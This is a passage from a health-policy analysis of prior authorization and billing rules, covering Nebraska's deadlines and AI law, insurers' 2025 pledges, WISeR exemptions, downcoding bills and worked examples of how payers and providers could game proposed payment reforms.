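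The interface requirement covers Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, the Children's Health Insurance Program and plans on the federal marketplace. Participants in the Peterson Health Technology Institute's workshop wanted to extend it to other commercial plans and to require medical-record software vendors to build in the connection. Without that connection, a doctor may not see the plan's requirements while ordering treatment.

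In April 2026, CMS also proposed requiring Medicare Advantage plans to decide urgent drug requests within 24 hours and others within 72 hours. The proposal would make plans disclose their denials and the outcomes of appeals, which would help researchers more than the deadlines would.

Patients can wait longer than a deadline suggests. In Nebraska, the seven-day deadline starts only when the insurer has all the information it needs. Suppose a practice requests therapy on March 1, the insurer asks for a therapist's note on March 6, and the note arrives on March 10. The insurer can answer on March 17, 16 days after the request, and still meet the deadline. Software that is good at finding missing documents could make such delays more common.

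If an insurer misses the deadline in Nebraska, the treatment counts as approved, which is an unusually strong penalty. The patient gets her care without waiting for a regulator to investigate. California's regulator can fine a late plan for each failure, but the money goes to a state fund. The Nebraska rule gives an insurer a reason to refuse a doubtful request just before the deadline, though a physician or clinical peer would still have to make that decision.

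Insurers' voluntary pledges of June 2025 also focus on speed. Insurers set a goal of answering 80 percent of complete electronic requests in real time by 2027. They also promised to require approval for fewer services and to explain their decisions better. Many promised that medical professionals would review denials made on clinical grounds, which the law already required of many insurers.

The real-time goal covers fewer requests than it seems to. At the current rate of automation, perhaps 400 out of 1,000 requests are electronic. If 300 of those are complete, an insurer can meet its goal by answering 240 of them in real time, which is 24 percent of all requests.

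There is little evidence of progress. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's April 2026 report, published ten months after the pledges, lists them but reports no results. Individual companies, including Humana and athenahealth, have reported faster answers, but those figures don't show how many services still need approval or whether patients get more of the care they need.

### Who gains from a refusal

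Of the five states, only Nebraska has an AI law that, as enacted, directly addresses payment for denials. The law bars an insurer's review company from being paid based on how many requests it denies and from rewarding or penalizing medical reviewers on that basis. WISeR's payment formula would be hard to reconcile with this rule, but state law doesn't govern traditional Medicare.

The Nebraska rule also has two gaps. A manager could judge reviewers by how closely they follow a forecast of nursing-home days, which would put them under the same pressure to refuse care even if the manager never counted denials. The rule also does not limit what the insurer's own software is built to achieve.

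An insurer that loses an appeal usually faces little financial penalty. For hospital care in Nebraska, it must pay the provider the contracted rate, which it would have paid if it had approved the care. Legislators could add a penalty for wrongful refusals, based on independent review of a random sample.

### Changing how much providers earn

Participants in the Peterson workshop generally supported adjusting prices to counter more intensive coding. They also discussed disclosure, audits and replacements for prior authorization. Each measure would protect the payer from one kind of gaming but give providers a new number to manage.

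| Measure | Who could lose | New proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Lower prices where coding jumps | Providers correcting old under-coding | Growth in high-level codes |
| Disclosure of AI-assisted coding | Providers that report it honestly | An "AI used" label |
| Review after treatment or payment | Providers with little cash in reserve | Money recovered |
| Exemption for reliable providers | Doctors with few requests; patients with unusual needs | Approval rate |
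| Payment for outcomes | Providers with sicker or poorer patients | Measured and adjusted outcomes |

#### Lower prices

The workshop's near-term idea is to adjust prices for level 4 and 5 visits at practices where coding suddenly becomes more intensive. Suppose a scribe raises a practice's level 4 visits from 450 to 550, which brings in $4,042 more at Medicare's rates. The payer could recover this by cutting the level 4 price by $7.35. If it made the same cut at every practice, one whose level 4 visits stayed at 450 would lose about $3,300.

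Limiting the cut to practices with sudden increases would avoid this, but would also penalize a practice that had started recording illnesses it used to miss. And if the cut applied only to rises of more than five percentage points in a year, a practice could raise its share by four points every year and never trigger it.

For hospitals, the workshop suggested adjusting the price of certain diagnosis groups. In an invented example, a group contains 100 severe cases that cost $20,000 each. Coding software adds 25 mild cases that cost $12,000 each, which lowers the average cost to $18,400. If the payer lowered its price to match, total payments would equal total costs, but a hospital that treated only severe cases would lose $1,600 on each. Splitting the group by severity would help that hospital but would create another boundary for coding software to target.

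In the longer term, payers could revalue services to reflect the time and effort they take when AI does part of the work. Unlike a search for fraud, this would address mild cases that are coded correctly. But someone would have to measure that time and effort, and doctors who still write their own notes would be paid as if they used AI.

#### Disclosure and later review

Providers could be required to state on each claim whether AI helped choose the code. Payers could then compare similar visits with and without AI, which current billing studies can't do directly. This label would stop being useful if nearly every note passed through some kind of AI. It would also penalize honest providers if payers audited every claim that carried it. Collecting the label for research before using it in payment decisions would reduce that risk.

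Reviewing care after treatment spares the patient the wait for approval, but the provider risks not being paid. A large hospital can absorb that loss more easily than a small practice, which may stop offering a treatment if payment is uncertain.

Audits after payment also need penalties beyond repayment. If a payer audits one level 4 visit in 50 and only takes back the $40.42 for each false code, a practice that upcodes loses an average of 81 cents per upcoded visit. Yet an auditor who keeps a share of the penalties has a reason to find errors, much as a WISeR vendor has a reason to refuse treatment.

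#### Exemptions from prior authorization

Exempting reliable providers from review saves work for both providers and reviewers. But WISeR's threshold is 90 percent approval on as few as ten requests, so chance strongly affects who qualifies. Over ten requests, a doctor whose requests each have a 90 percent chance of approval would miss the threshold about 26 percent of the time, and one with an 85 percent chance would reach it about 54 percent of the time.

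Doctors can also raise their approval rate by submitting fewer doubtful requests. If 17 of a doctor's 20 requests would be approved, leaving out two of the other three raises her rate from 85 to 94 percent. Once exempt, she no longer faces the review that discouraged those requests, so the payer would need to check a sample of her later decisions.

Another idea from the workshop is to let providers skip review if they accept a lower price. Suppose a practice could skip review of a $1,000 injection by accepting 5 percent less. A practice that was sure of approval would lose $50 by skipping review and save only the $20 to $30 that a request costs, so it would probably send the request. A practice that expected a refusal would accept the $950. The payer would then be paying without review for the treatments it most wanted to check.

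#### Payment for outcomes

Paying for better health comes closest to rewarding what patients want. It would give a hospital a reason to care whether a woman with a broken hip can walk again, as well as whether she left on schedule. But outcomes depend on how ill patients were to begin with, so a fair payment has to adjust for that, partly using recorded diagnoses.

Suppose a hospital has ten deaths in a year, and ten were expected based on the illnesses in its patients' records. It then buys software that records more illness, and the expected number rises to 12.5. The hospital now appears to have 20 percent fewer deaths than expected, although the number of deaths hasn't changed. But if expected deaths weren't adjusted for patients' illnesses, the hospital would have a reason to avoid the sickest patients. Independent assessments of pain or walking would be harder to inflate than billing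 codes, but they would cost more to collect.

### Bills against downcoding

In their 2026 sessions, legislators introduced House Bill 1944 in Missouri and Senate Bill 173 in Indiana to restrict insurers' use of AI for downcoding. The Peterson Health Technology Institute lists both bills as introduced and gives no outcome for either. Illinois has set limits on downcoding that start in 2028.

Such laws would help practices that lose money to automatic cuts, including those that never bought a scribe, but would leave insurers with the cost of more intensive coding. An insurer that can no longer lower individual bills might negotiate lower prices for every visit, ask for more records or raise premiums. If a bill restricted only cuts made with AI, an insurer could also return to a simple rule, such as paying for a cold at no more than level 3, and the practice would lose the same amount.

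A more balanced law would require the insurer to read the record before lowering a code, and require the provider to repay more than the difference when the record doesn't support the code. Both sides would have to spend time on every disputed visit, which may be hard to justify for $40.42.

### Rules for one side at a time

Most of the AI rules bind insurers and the companies that review requests for them. Providers supported several of these rules. The Maryland Hospital Association's *House Bill 820* (2025) expressed "strong support" for the state's AI law, and the Texas Medical Association's *2025 Legislative Wrap-Up* (2025) counts the Texas law among the association's successes. The laws can be fair even though providers backed them, since a wrongful refusal can leave a patient without care, but these organizations have little reason to ask for limits on providers' own coding software.

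Providers are mainly subject to billing rules that predate AI. Nebraska's law lets an insurer withhold payment for approved care if the provider "knowingly and materially misrepresented" the patient's history in order to deceive. A false sentence that software added and nobody noticed would probably not meet that test. KFF reports that a proposed federal regulation would remove some transparency requirements for developers of health software, including those about the data behind their AI.

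Regulators have broad powers over insurers' software but have made little visible use of them. California can fine a plan for breaking its law, and Texas and Nebraska can audit automated systems at any time. KFF's May 2026 review mentions no case in which a state penalized an insurer under an AI law, and Kwei's presentation reports no penalties in Maryland.

Enforcement so far has relied on other rules. The Labor Department's case over bulk automatic denials ended in a settlement that set up a fund to compensate patients. Maryland fined Cigna $80,000 for downcoding and ordered it to stop. At Medicare's rates, an insurer would save that much by lowering about 2,000 visits from level 4 to level 3, so the order probably mattered more than the fine.

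Large providers can also put pressure on an insurer by leaving its network. *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* (Raza, Gerke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Minnesota organization HealthPartners announced it would stop accepting UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage plans in 2025. HealthPartners blamed a denial rate ten times that of other insurers, and the two eventually reached an agreement. Small practices lack this leverage, and patients can lose their doctors during negotiations.

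No agency in KFF's account is responsible for following a patient through both the insurer's and the hospital's systems. State insurance departments supervise insurers, the Labor Department supervises private employers' plans, and CMS supervises Medicare. An insurance regulator may see more refusals without knowing whether hospitals have started sending weaker requests. Similarly, an auditor who finds fewer false codes in a hospital's bills may not know whether the hospital has started to turn away complex patients.

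Maryland may come closest to examining coding and denials together. Kwei describes a proposal by the Maryland Health Care Commission to collect all claims, including denied ones, with their billing codes. The state could then check whether coding and denials rise together at the same hospitals. The proposal would still leave out ERISA plans, and claims can't show whether patients recovered.

The hospitals want the state to use such data for more than annual reports. The Maryland Hospital Association's *Workgroup to Study the Rise in Adverse Decisions* (2026) reports that denied payments grew 47 percent between 2019 and 2024, an increase of about $166 million. The figure comes from the hospitals, which lost the money, and it predates Maryland's AI law. The growth could reflect stricter insurers, higher prices or more aggressive billing, and separating these causes would require data from both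 hospitals and insurers.

Maryland's regulator is also looking for evidence on patients missing from these figures. In a presentation, Kwei asks what data could show how many people stop treatment early because their insurer refused to cover it or because they feared it would.
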